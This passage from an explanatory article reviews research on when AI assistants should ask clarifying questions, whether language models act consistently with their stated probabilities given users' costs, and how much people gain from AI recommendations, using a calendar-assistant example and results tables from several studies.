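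These figures come from a version of REVOIR that had examples of users' preferences in its prompt. It satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users who appeared in the examples and 56.0% for new users. Without the examples, it satisfied 51.5% and 49.5%. That is still better than the fine-tuned model but about the same as an agent that always asks, which needed 11 times as many questions. REVOIR's lead of about 6 percentage points over always asking therefore depends on the examples.

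The second task consists of ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. A language model scores each final answer from 0 to 1. REVOIR's costs depend on a word budget. Messages within the budget cost nothing, and longer ones cost more the further they exceed it. The table shows results for the small model Llama-3.1-8B, first when its answer ends the conversation and then when the user can correct it:

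| Method | Questions (answer is final) | Score | Questions (user can correct) | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.562 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.568 |
| Fixed uncertainty threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.541 |
| Answering at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |

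ReAct is a common way of prompting agents, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each step and decides for itself whether to ask a question. On this model it did about as well as REVOIR. With a medium budget, REVOIR asked 4.0 questions and scored 0.544, almost the same as ReAct with 3.8 questions. REVOIR's main advantage here is that its budget can be adjusted. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each question or correction and compared the best setting of each method. REVOIR then scored higher whenever the penalty was above 0.008 points (0.002 if the user could correct the answer).

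REVOIR was also the only method that asked fewer questions when corrections were possible. The total number of questions and corrections fell from 5.6 to 3.9 with the largest budget but rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2, with the smallest.

REVOIR's lead over ReAct was clearer on larger models. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also varied how much GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before responding. ReAct asked very few questions at any setting above "low," and the extra reasoning improved the answers only slightly and unevenly. The researchers suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to write a better answer, not to check whether it has understood the question. They saw similar behavior in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, but they did not test the most capable models of late 2026.

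Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also avoided the choice by covering several meanings in one answer. Asked about *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four or five versions. With more reasoning, it scored higher by answering at once than with any method that asked questions. Covering every meaning is a good strategy here because the scoring doesn't penalize length. It works for facts, since the user can skip what they don't need, but not for actions such as sending a client an invitation, where the assistant has to choose one version.

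### Fixed thresholds and information gain

A simpler approach is to ask whenever uncertainty exceeds a fixed level. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses this idea to produce training data for a model that decides when to ask. Five language models answer the same request, and a program groups answers with the same meaning. The entropy across groups measures uncertainty and is zero when all the answers agree. A request counts as unclear if the entropy is at least 0.45. A four-to-one split already gives 0.50, so in practice the rule is to ask unless all five models agree.

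A second check uses a language model to judge whether the request lacks important information. The two checks disagreed on 28–52% of requests, depending on the dataset, and another model decided those cases. Disagreement between answers is therefore a rough guide to whether a request is unclear.

The trained model correctly judged whether a question was needed for 82%, 87% and 65% of requests on three benchmarks. Always asking would be right for 62%, 88% and 50%, so the model did slightly worse than that on the second benchmark. Gilbert raised the same objection to Finley's tornado forecasts, which were right less often than a constant forecast would have been.

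CLAIM's threshold doesn't depend on how bad a question or a mistake would be for the user. For a yes-or-no probability, an entropy threshold of 0.45 would mean asking every user whenever the probability is between 0.17 and 0.83. For the cautious user at 0.85, B would then ask 820 questions about the messages to which it gives a probability of 0.2, and its relative value would fall from 0.21 to −0.22. A would send invitations at a probability of 0.9 instead of asking, and its value would fall from 0.32 to −0.11.

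Other methods choose the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most. This reduction is the information gain, and it can differ greatly from the value of information. The table compares them for a correct yes-or-no answer about a meeting:

| Probability that the user wants the meeting | Information gain (bits) | Value to user at 0.85 (minutes) | Value to user at 0.25 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
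| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The information gain is the same at 0.2 and 0.8, but for the cautious user the answer is worth four times as much at 0.8 as at 0.2. For the user at 0.25, it is worth three times as much at 0.2 as at 0.8. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of their method, in which the only goal is to be certain what the user means. When they tested this version on the ambiguous questions with the largest budget, it asked 9.1 questions and scored 0.536, while REVOIR asked 5.6 and scored 0.553.

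Information gain is still useful for teaching a model to ask specific questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of an agent handling the customer service tasks of τ-bench. The reward for a question is how much the answer raises the log probability that the model assigns to the user's true goal. During training, the simulated user gives information only in reply to specific questions, because otherwise a vague "Can you tell me more?" would get a high reward.

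Adding the question-asking model raised success rates by an average of 3.7% across five agents, with only 0.3 extra steps per task. In a more detailed comparison, the agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without questions, 14.9% with an untrained model asking them, and 17.8% with the trained model, which stepped in less than a third as often as the untrained one. The gain is small, at about two more successes in 115 retail tasks and one or two more in 50 airline tasks. It also depended on the reward used in training. When Deng and colleagues instead used a language model to reward questions that looked good, the success rate fell to 13.2%.

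### When the answer is wrong

Users may misread a question or answer without thinking. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, give a rule for this situation. They study assistants that keep a long-term record of a user's preferences and must decide whether an apparent change is genuine. Suppose a share ε of answers is wrong, and a question costs κ times as much as a mistake. An assistant that asks and follows the answer has an expected cost of κ + ε, measured in mistakes. One that relies on its best guess has an expected cost of e, its probability of being wrong. It should therefore ask when

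e > κ + ε.

If asking a question is 5% as bad as making a mistake and 10% of answers are wrong, the assistant should ask only when its best guess has more than a 15% chance of being wrong.

The rule assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, that "yes" and "no" answers are equally likely to be wrong, and that the assistant follows the answer whatever it believed before. Hossain and colleagues note that an assistant that combines the answer with its earlier evidence may gain from asking in more cases. They also say the result doesn't show how accurate real answers are. Instead of applying the rule, their own system asks when its entropy exceeds a fixed threshold, which they set to allow at most one question per 12 interactions.

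Wrong answers do more harm when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If 10% of answers are wrong, the assistant should ask the cautious user only when its probability is between 0.61 and 0.92, instead of between 0.33 and 0.94. A's relative value falls from 0.32 to 0.10, while B's is 0.21, so B is the better choice again.

The lower threshold rises so much because a "yes" may no longer be enough to justify acting. If the probability that the user wants the meeting is 0.3 and answers are wrong 10% of the time, a "yes" raises the probability to 0.79. That is below the 0.85 needed to send an invitation, so the assistant would do nothing after either answer, and asking would waste time.

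Unhelpful answers do less damage than wrong ones because they waste the user's time without misleading the assistant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had their simulated user respond to 20% of questions and answers with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR wasn't designed to account for such replies, but its final answers still scored highest on both models tested. If the cautious user gave an unhelpful reply 20% of the time, each useful answer would take 1.25 minutes instead of 1, and the assistant should ask when its probability is between 0.42 and 0.93.

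## Whether an assistant acts on its own stated probabilities

The calculations for calendar assistants A and B assume that each one acts exactly when its stated probability passes the user's threshold. A real assistant's probability may be wrong, or its action may not follow from its probability, much as Murphy's inconsistent forecaster announces something other than what they believe.

### Splitting the regret

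Sun and colleagues separate the two failures by comparing three actions: the one the assistant takes, the one its stated probability implies, and the one that is best given the true probability. Let L(action) be the expected cost of an action, always calculated with the true probability. Then

total regret = L(action taken) − L(best action)

belief loss = L(implied action) − L(best action)

residual = L(action taken) − L(implied action)

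and total regret = belief loss + residual.

The belief loss is the regret that would remain if a simple program applied the user's threshold to the assistant's stated probability. The residual is what the user loses or gains because the assistant, rather than the program, makes the decision.

For the user who loses 5 minutes to an unwanted entry and 15 to a missed meeting, the threshold for creating an entry is 0.25. When A states 0.3, the true probability is 0.2. The user then loses an average of 0.8 × 5 = 4 minutes if A creates an entry and 0.2 × 15 = 3 if it does nothing, so A should do nothing, even though 0.3 is above the threshold. When A states 0.5, the true probability is 0.4, and A should create an entry because the user loses an average of 3 minutes if it does and 6 if it doesn't.

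| Stated | True | Action taken | Total regret | Belief loss | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | Creates an entry | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | Does nothing | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Creates an entry | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Does nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In the second row the residual is negative because the assistant's action is better than the one its stated probability would support. This can happen by luck, or because the assistant acted on a different estimate from the one it reported. In the third row the stated probability is wrong, but the error does no harm.

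Over all 1,000 messages, A has a belief loss of 200 minutes if its probabilities are taken at face value, one minute for each message it gives 0.3. B has none, since its probabilities match the frequencies. But Sun and colleagues define the true probability as the best estimate the evidence allows, so belief loss includes poor resolution as well as poor calibration. If a careful reader could pick out the 164 wanted meetings among the messages B gives 0.2, B's failure to do so would count as belief loss.

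Nobody knows the true probability for a real message, but an evaluator can still estimate the average residual from outcomes. The estimate is the loss from the mistakes the assistant made minus the loss from the mistakes it would have made by acting on its stated probabilities. The remaining loss mixes belief loss with uncertainty that no assistant could remove.

### Results on problems with known answers

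Sun and colleagues built problems in which they knew the true probability. Each problem lists past cases, with up to five yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no outcome, and presents a new case. In separate conversations, a model either estimates the probability of a "yes" or decides whether to predict "yes" under stated penalties. The nine pairs of penalties have thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

With one feature or none, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning had no regret at any threshold. At high reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3 Flash) did equally well. The table shows some of the results with five features. A regret of 0.02 means 2% of the cost of the worse mistake, and rounding means the parts don't always add up exactly:

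| Model | Reasoning | Total regret | Belief loss | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | None | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | None | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

For the models that reasoned, belief loss was the larger part of their total loss. GPT-5.5's belief loss was about the same with and without reasoning, so its improvement with reasoning came from better actions.

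Some of this belief loss comes from the design of the problems. In the benchmark, the outcome depends only on how many features are present, but the prompt doesn't mention this. A model that looks up past cases with exactly the same features gets a different answer. That approach is reasonable, but it gives a weak estimate when only about five of the 300 cases match. When Sun and colleagues scored the models against these exact matches instead, GPT-5.5's total regret at medium reasoning fell from 0.021 to about zero, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.022 to 0.003. The strongest models had mostly assumed a different rule from the benchmark's and made few errors under that rule.

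Gemini 3.5 Flash's results are harder to explain this way. Its belief loss barely changed with the new reference, and its residual became more negative. Its decisions were consistently better than its stated probabilities. Replacing each model's decisions with those obtained by applying the threshold to its stated probabilities would have raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's regret from 0.016 to 0.026 but cut GPT-5.4 Mini's from 0.057 to 0.014.

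A residual can also have two causes. The model may be unable to work out the best action, or it may act on a probability other than the one it reports. To tell these apart, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 its own stated probability and asked only for the action. The table shows how often the action matched the probability:

| How the researchers asked for the action | No reasoning | Medium reasoning |
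|---|---|---|
| In a separate conversation | 87.0% | 98.4% |
| After the model had stated its probability | 89.9% | 99.8% |
| With the probability but no evidence | 87.7% | 100% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.5 made almost no errors when it was given the probability, so most of its few mismatches in separate conversations probably came from using two different estimates. Without reasoning, it got about one action in eight wrong even when given the probability, which suggests that it had trouble comparing the costs.

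### Training on hail warnings

One of Sun and colleagues' tasks uses HailFinder, a 56-variable probability model of severe weather around Denver that Murphy helped design in the 1990s. A language model reads a short description of seven atmospheric conditions, estimates the probability of significant or severe hail, and decides whether to issue a warning under stated costs. HailFinder supplies the true probability.

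The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, in four ways. One rewarded it for probabilities close to the true one, and another for decisions with low regret. A third mixed the two kinds of exercise. In the fourth, the model stated a probability and then chose an action in the same conversation, with a reward for an accurate probability and another for an action that followed from it. Negative figures in the table are improvements over the untrained model:

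| Training | Belief loss | Total regret, decision asked separately | Total regret, decision asked after the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Decisions only | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Both, as separate exercises | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Probability, then matching action | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Training on probabilities made the model's stated probabilities much better but hardly improved its warnings, unless it had just written its probability down. Training on decisions produced good warnings, but the model still stated poor probabilities of hail. It had apparently learned which conditions call for a warning at which costs. Most of its advantage disappeared when it had to state a probability first. Such a model might do well on its own, but it would be little help to a user who wanted to check its reasoning or decide for themselves.

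Only the mixed exercises helped substantially in both formats. The results were less consistent for a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Training it on probabilities alone made its hail warnings worse in both formats.

On the artificial problems, Qwen models trained at four of the thresholds improved about as much at the other five. On a medical task, training on decisions or on mixed exercises also helped when the models had a third option, deferring the decision.

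### Estimates that move with the payoffs

An assistant's estimate of what the user wants shouldn't depend on how bad a mistake would be, just as the probability of rain doesn't depend on who owns an umbrella. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested this on six small models, versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They took 200 cases from 20 public datasets in fields such as finance, medicine and education, and wrote each one in prose. Each model first estimated the probability of an event from the evidence alone. In a new conversation, it received the same evidence and a decision to make, and gave a probability and an action together.

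One case is a 27-year-old student who has passed none of their courses. Offering support to a student who would have stayed costs 100, and failing to support one who drops out costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or 9%. The threshold ranges from 9% to 91% across five pairs of costs. Eight wordings present the same choice as, for example, an intervention, an insurance policy or a bet.

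When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same reply. Tossing a coin would contradict it half the time. Adding the payoffs also shifted the stated probabilities by about 0.16 to 0.24, after the researchers removed the variation expected between repeated answers. Such a shift can hide a contradiction between a model's original estimate and its decision. Suppose a model puts the chance of dropping out at 30%, then lowers it to 5% once the payoffs are included, and offers no support. The decision is consistent with the 5%, but the model changed its estimate without any new evidence.

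Asking the models to reason step by step reduced contradictions to 5–8% of cases for the three most coherent models. The rate was still at least 15% for each of the others.

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on examples of coherent decisions, each giving the model's own original probability followed by the action it implied. This trains a model to keep its estimate steady and act on it, but doesn't improve the estimate. Models trained to answer directly contradicted themselves less in every comparison, and almost as rarely in fields they had not trained on. They had more trouble with new wordings, and when training left out a whole type of payoff, such as bets and trades, 16–43% of decisions still contradicted the stated probability. Models trained to show their working did better on familiar wordings, with errors below 2% for three of them. But on types of payoff they had never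 seen, three of the six did worse than they had before training when simply asked to reason step by step.

### When a cost is missing

A user who asks for help with their calendar will rarely say how many minutes they would lose by missing a meeting. In a second test, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both figures for lost time with an irrelevant sentence of the same length in half of the problems. In the student's case, the model might be told that support takes about 45 minutes to arrange, but not how much time is lost if the support is unnecessary. It should then give a probability, name the missing figure and make no decision.

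When answering directly, the models without fine-tuning correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was missing, in only 11–43% of problems. Always replying that nothing was missing would have been right in 50%. Step-by-step reasoning and a worked example helped the larger models, but none got above 87%. Fine-tuning raised the figure to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the rest.

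The fine-tuned models were now good at spotting a missing cost but still got 12–27% of the complete problems wrong. Yamin and colleagues therefore split the task between two models. One checks whether all the costs are there and passes complete problems to the other, which specializes in deciding. For five of the six models, this pair handled 88–99% of problems correctly from start to finish. An assistant could use the same arrangement to decide when to ask a user about costs, but the models in this test never had to ask the question or use the answer.

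### Costs the model brings with it

A model may also be told how bad the user considers each outcome and still apply different penalties. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout to diagnose patients or defer the decision. They worked out which penalties would best explain each model's choices, given its stated probabilities. They then told each model which penalties to use and repeated the calculation.

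In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the models usually moved toward the costs they had been given, but some stopped short, some went too far, and a minority moved in the wrong direction. GPT-5 was the most likely to stop short with minimal reasoning and the most likely to end up close to the target with high reasoning. These results are more mixed than Sun and colleagues' summary that models revert to their own preferences.

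Acting as though a user's ratio were lower than it is can lose the user a lot of time. The cautious calendar user has a ratio of 0.85, so if A's probabilities are taken at face value, it should create entries only for the messages it gives a probability of 0.9. If A behaved as though the ratio were 0.65, it would also create entries for the messages it gives 0.7, and the user would lose 1,350 minutes instead of 850. Creating no entries at all would lose only 750.

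When asked what costs they used, the models gave answers that matched only 24–60% of their decisions, while costs inferred from their behavior matched 61–82%. When the prompt included the model's own earlier probability, 85–100% of its choices fitted a single set of costs, but the models also deferred less often. Supplying the probability therefore changed their apparent preferences as well as their consistency.

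Penalties for wrong quiz answers can have even less effect. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or abstain, with one point for a right answer and a penalty of up to 100 for a wrong one. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models almost never abstained, and their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty. Telling them to use that confidence to decide whether to answer made no real difference.

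Wang and colleagues then decided when each model should answer by applying the right threshold to its stated confidence. On the very hard questions of HLE, this improved the score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5 mini went from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Yet all ten still scored below zero, the score for never answering. The threshold had removed the residual, leaving only belief loss. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, was on average 91% confident, with a calibration error of 0.84.

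### Work contracts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion about decisions. They offered Llama, GPT and Claude models a series of nine contracts, each to write a short Python program. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one lost $1, and declining cost nothing. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while a model that perfectly predicted its own success would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined, with no hidden reasoning. It saw the result of each contract it accepted before getting the next offer.

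Every model was overconfident, and remained so after repeated failures. But nearly all their decisions fitted a rule of accepting when the stated chance of success was above a threshold, which could depend on the profit so far. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the stated confidence, and that poor results came mainly from overconfidence.

This test is weaker than it sounds. To maximize profit, as instructed, a model should accept any contract with a better than 50% chance of success. Instead of checking decisions against that threshold, Barkan and colleagues used whichever threshold best fitted each model's decisions at each level of profit. A model that accepts nearly every contract will fit some low threshold almost perfectly, whatever its confidence. The payoffs also never changed, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model would adjust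 its threshold if they did. The models in Wang and colleagues' quiz failed to make that adjustment.

The fitted thresholds were generally higher than 50%, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. A higher threshold helps an overconfident model. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance of success on a contract when its real chance is 40%. Accepting would lose 20 cents on average, so its belief loss is 20 cents. If it declines because its threshold is above 60%, it loses nothing, and its residual is −20 cents.

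Claude Sonnet 3.5 seems to have learned to do this. By the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits had risen. Its stated confidence had fallen much less than its acceptance rate, and it had become no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 received the same kind of results but barely changed its behavior and made almost no profit.

### Why the results differ

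The table compares how often actions agreed with stated probabilities:

| Study | Models | Probability and action | Threshold | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | Asked separately | From stated costs | 98% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | Asked separately | From stated costs | 87% |
| Yamin and colleagues (20 domains) | Six small models, answering directly | Asked together | From stated costs | 50–75% |
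| Wang and colleagues | Ten models, high penalties | Asked together | From stated penalties | 12–62% |
| Barkan and colleagues | Llama, GPT and Claude, no hidden reasoning | Asked together | Fitted to the decisions | Nearly all |

Much of the difference probably comes from the models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) put 16 questions about each case to nine models of varying ability. The cases came from kidney disease screening, a party game called Werewolf, and social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision and described the stakes as a threshold, as the harm from each error, or as a bet. For the strongest models, one stated probability predicted the other answers at least 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined. GPT-5.6 Terra also followed the requested thresholds closely in all three wordings.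 Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was described as a bet. This test only used thresholds from 5% to 33%, so it doesn't cover users who need the assistant to be cautious about acting.

Reasoning also helps, but it isn't enough in every task. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning had the lowest agreement in Wang and colleagues' quiz, at 12%, which they attribute to models' strong tendency to answer. Sun and colleagues' problems state the penalties in the prompt and tell the model to choose the label with the lower expected penalty, which reduces the influence of that tendency. Everyday requests seldom include such instructions, so the 98% for GPT-5.5 may be higher than it would be in everyday use.

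How researchers ask for a model's probability and its decision can raise or lower the measured agreement between them. If they ask in separate conversations, the two may disagree by chance, because the model may reason differently each time. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model had followed. Asking for both together avoids this problem, but the model may then pick a probability to suit its decision. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that stated confidence can depend more on whether a model chooses to answer than on whether the answer is right. On one benchmark, Gemma 4 31B stated 100% confidence in 292 of 296 replies. If a stated probability only reflects a decision the model has already made, close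 agreement between the two is weak evidence that the probability guided the action.

A model's actions can also contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* by predicting patients' true diagnoses, first from a model's stated probability alone and then from that probability and the model's decision together. If the probability contained everything the model used, adding the decision shouldn't help. But adding it reduced the prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 at high reasoning and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. This would explain how a residual can be negative for reasons other than luck.

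### What to repair

If the residual is large and positive, the simplest repair is to have the model output the probability and let software compare it with the user's threshold. This would have removed about three quarters of GPT-5.4 Mini's regret on the five-feature problems. It also makes the assistant easier to adjust, because a change in the user's costs requires changing only one number in the program. If the model has to make the decision, letting it reason and having it write down its probability first both take little effort to try before fine-tuning.

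None of this fixes belief loss. An overconfident model that follows the right rule still accepts contracts it can't complete. It needs recalibration, better information or both.

A negative residual calls for more care because the two faults partly cancel out. Suppose a model accepts contracts only when it is at least 80% confident, and it succeeds on 55% of those where it states exactly 80%, which is enough to make accepting them profitable. If its developers recalibrate its confidence so that 80% becomes 55%, but the model keeps its 80% threshold, it will reject all of those contracts. The developers would have to lower the threshold to 50% at the same time. Before making either change, they should test both together on new cases and compare the user's losses with those under the unchanged model.

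## Recommendations that a person is free to ignore

Many assistants leave the final decision to the user. B might recommend a calendar entry instead of creating one, and the user can accept or ignore the recommendation. How much the user loses then depends on the user's judgment as well as the assistant's.

### What the user would have done alone

The value of a recommendation is how much it reduces the user's expense compared with deciding alone. The user's own judgment is usually a harder baseline to beat than the base rate, because most people know more than how often they want a meeting. They recognize senders and remember earlier conversations.

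The user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.65 loses 13 minutes to an unwanted entry and 7 to a missed meeting. Suppose B recommends entries for the 80 messages it gives 0.95, and the user follows this advice exactly. The saving depends on what the user would have done without B:

| Entries the user would create alone | Minutes lost alone | Minutes lost with B | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,750 | 1,270 | 480 |
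| 60 of the 76 that B gets right | 1,330 | 1,270 | 60 |
| The same 80 as B | 1,270 | 1,270 | 0 |
| All 76 that B gets right, but not the 4 it gets wrong | 1,218 | 1,270 | −52 |

B's advice is 95% accurate in every row. In the third row it is worth nothing because it repeats what the user already knows, although it might still save the user time reading the messages.

Advice can also be worth more to someone with good judgment of their own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient, a positive result means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient, and they rely on independent evidence, the chance is 83%. If 6.5% is too low to justify treatment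 and 83% is high enough, a positive result from either one would lead to treatment only when the other agrees.

To measure the value of advice, we therefore need to know what people would do without it. Doswell and Brooks describe a study by Leigh of airport forecasts, which one airline used to decide whether its planes needed extra fuel in case they had to divert. Leigh estimated that the forecasts saved the airline about 7 million Australian dollars a year on international flights to one airport, assuming that every flight would carry the extra fuel without them. Most airlines required the extra fuel whatever the forecast, so the forecasts saved them nothing.

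Doswell and Brooks suggest studying what users do when a forecast doesn't arrive, since no public weather service should withhold one as an experiment. With the user's consent, the developers of a calendar assistant could withhold some recommendations at random and compare the results.

### Following some of the advice

If the user at 0.65 follows a random half of B's recommendations and otherwise creates no entries, the saving falls from 480 minutes to 240, and B's relative value falls from 0.27 to 0.14.

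People rarely choose at random, though, and their choices can matter more than how often they comply. Suppose A recommends an entry whenever its stated probability is at least 0.5. It makes 300 recommendations, 180 of them for wanted meetings. The same user would lose time by following them all, but could gain or lose much more by following half:

| Recommendations followed | Wanted | Unwanted | Relative value |
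|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 180 | 120 | −0.17 |
| 150 at random | 90 | 60 | −0.09 |
| 150, all for wanted meetings | 150 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 150, including every unwanted meeting | 30 | 120 | −0.77 |

Users do better than the advice if they know something A doesn't, such as which senders are selling something, and worse if the messages that persuade them are mostly sales pitches.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two sources of loss. They define reliance as how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They then compare the person with two ideal decision makers who have the same information, the second of whom must follow the AI as often as the person does. The reliance loss is how much worse the second ideal decision maker does than the first, and it comes from following too much or too little advice. The discrimination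 loss is how much worse the person does than the second, and it comes from following the wrong advice.

Suppose the user follows 150 of A's recommendations, 110 for meetings they want and 40 for meetings they don't, and saves 250 minutes. A reader who could identify all 180 wanted meetings would save 1,260 minutes by following all of those recommendations, or 1,050 by following only 150. The reliance loss is the difference between those two figures, 210 minutes, and the discrimination loss is the difference between 1,050 and 250, 800 minutes. Persuading this user to trust A more would do little good unless they also got better at spotting its mistakes.

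Many researchers instead call reliance appropriate when people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Guo and colleagues argue that this definition leads to contradictions. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they would seem to rely on it too little, yet researchers have found that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which the definition counts as relying on it too much.

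Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three experiments, including one by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They did better than either people or the AI alone. Explaining the AI's answers did not significantly improve their results further, which Bansal and colleagues attributed to overreliance. Guo and colleagues found very little reliance loss. People followed the AI slightly too often, but they lost far more by misjudging which questions to follow it on.

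In the second experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better that even an ideal decision maker would have gained little from the human judgments. In the third, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. With the AI's help, they did better than people without it when they stated a probability, but about the same when they made a yes-or-no prediction.

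The main benchmark in these analyses assumes that every outcome can be predicted from the details of the case. This overstates how well an ideal decision maker could do and so inflates the discrimination loss, but Guo and colleagues report the same conclusions with a more conservative benchmark.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that studies of this kind have mostly used AI models that choose a label. Their results may therefore not carry over to conversations with an assistant. The paper adds that some researchers don't measure reliance and instead compare the results people get with AI to those they get alone. This comparison is needed to calculate value.

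### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues show that a person's gain from advice equals the value its new information would have if used perfectly, minus the loss from using it badly. The result holds for squared error and similar measures. Even informative advice can do harm if that loss is larger than the value of the information.

Advice can leave people worse off if they treat an AI's opinion as independent of their own when both draw on the same evidence. Suppose the cautious user, who sends an invitation only when the chance of wanting the meeting is above 85%, reads a message and correctly estimates that chance at 60%. The message has raised the odds from the base rate of 1:3 to 3:2, a factor of 4.5. The assistant reads the same message and also gives 60%. If the user treats this as separate evidence and multiplies by 4.5 again, the odds become 6.75:1, or 87%. The user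 then sends an invitation and loses 6.8 minutes on average. Without the advice, they would have done nothing and lost an average of 1.8 minutes.

In Amin and colleagues' mathematical model, people who always make this error still gain from an AI whose information is mostly different from theirs. When the two overlap more, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and only a stronger one improves them. When the overlap is very large, advice never helps, so in the model people should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide without them.

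In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether new information makes advice more useful. They measured new information as the best result anyone could get from seeing both the person's decisions and the AI's advice, minus the best result from seeing the person's decisions alone.

They asked 421 Americans to estimate the prices of 12 houses each, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers labeled two of them, including the year of remodeling, only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y." One AI model used all six facts, with noise added to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four that participants could understand. Both were off by about 14% on average, but by the researchers' measure the first offered much more new information.

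The measure puts the possible gain in accuracy at 4.61 percentage points for the first model and 2.00 for the second. The first model actually reduced participants' average error by 6.24 points and the second by 5.96, a small difference given that the first model's possible gain was more than twice as large. Both reductions exceed the measure's limits because it assumes someone has already corrected any consistent bias in people's guesses. No one had corrected the participants' bias, and either model could do so.

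Some participants also saw an explanation that highlighted where the AI was using information people tended to lack. With the explanation, the first model clearly did better, reducing errors by 6.94 points compared with 5.31 for the second. Without it, the first model reduced errors by about 5.9 points and the second by about 6.3, inferred from the published averages on the assumption that the groups were of similar size. The extra information therefore seems to have helped only when the explanation pointed it out.

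Guo and colleagues also analyzed data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's own judgments about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgments contained only about 30%, so they left much of the AI's information unused.

### A recommendation or a probability

A recommendation applies one threshold to everyone, regardless of what each person stands to lose by acting or not acting. Users who are given a probability can apply their own threshold instead, but they have to know what that threshold is and use it.

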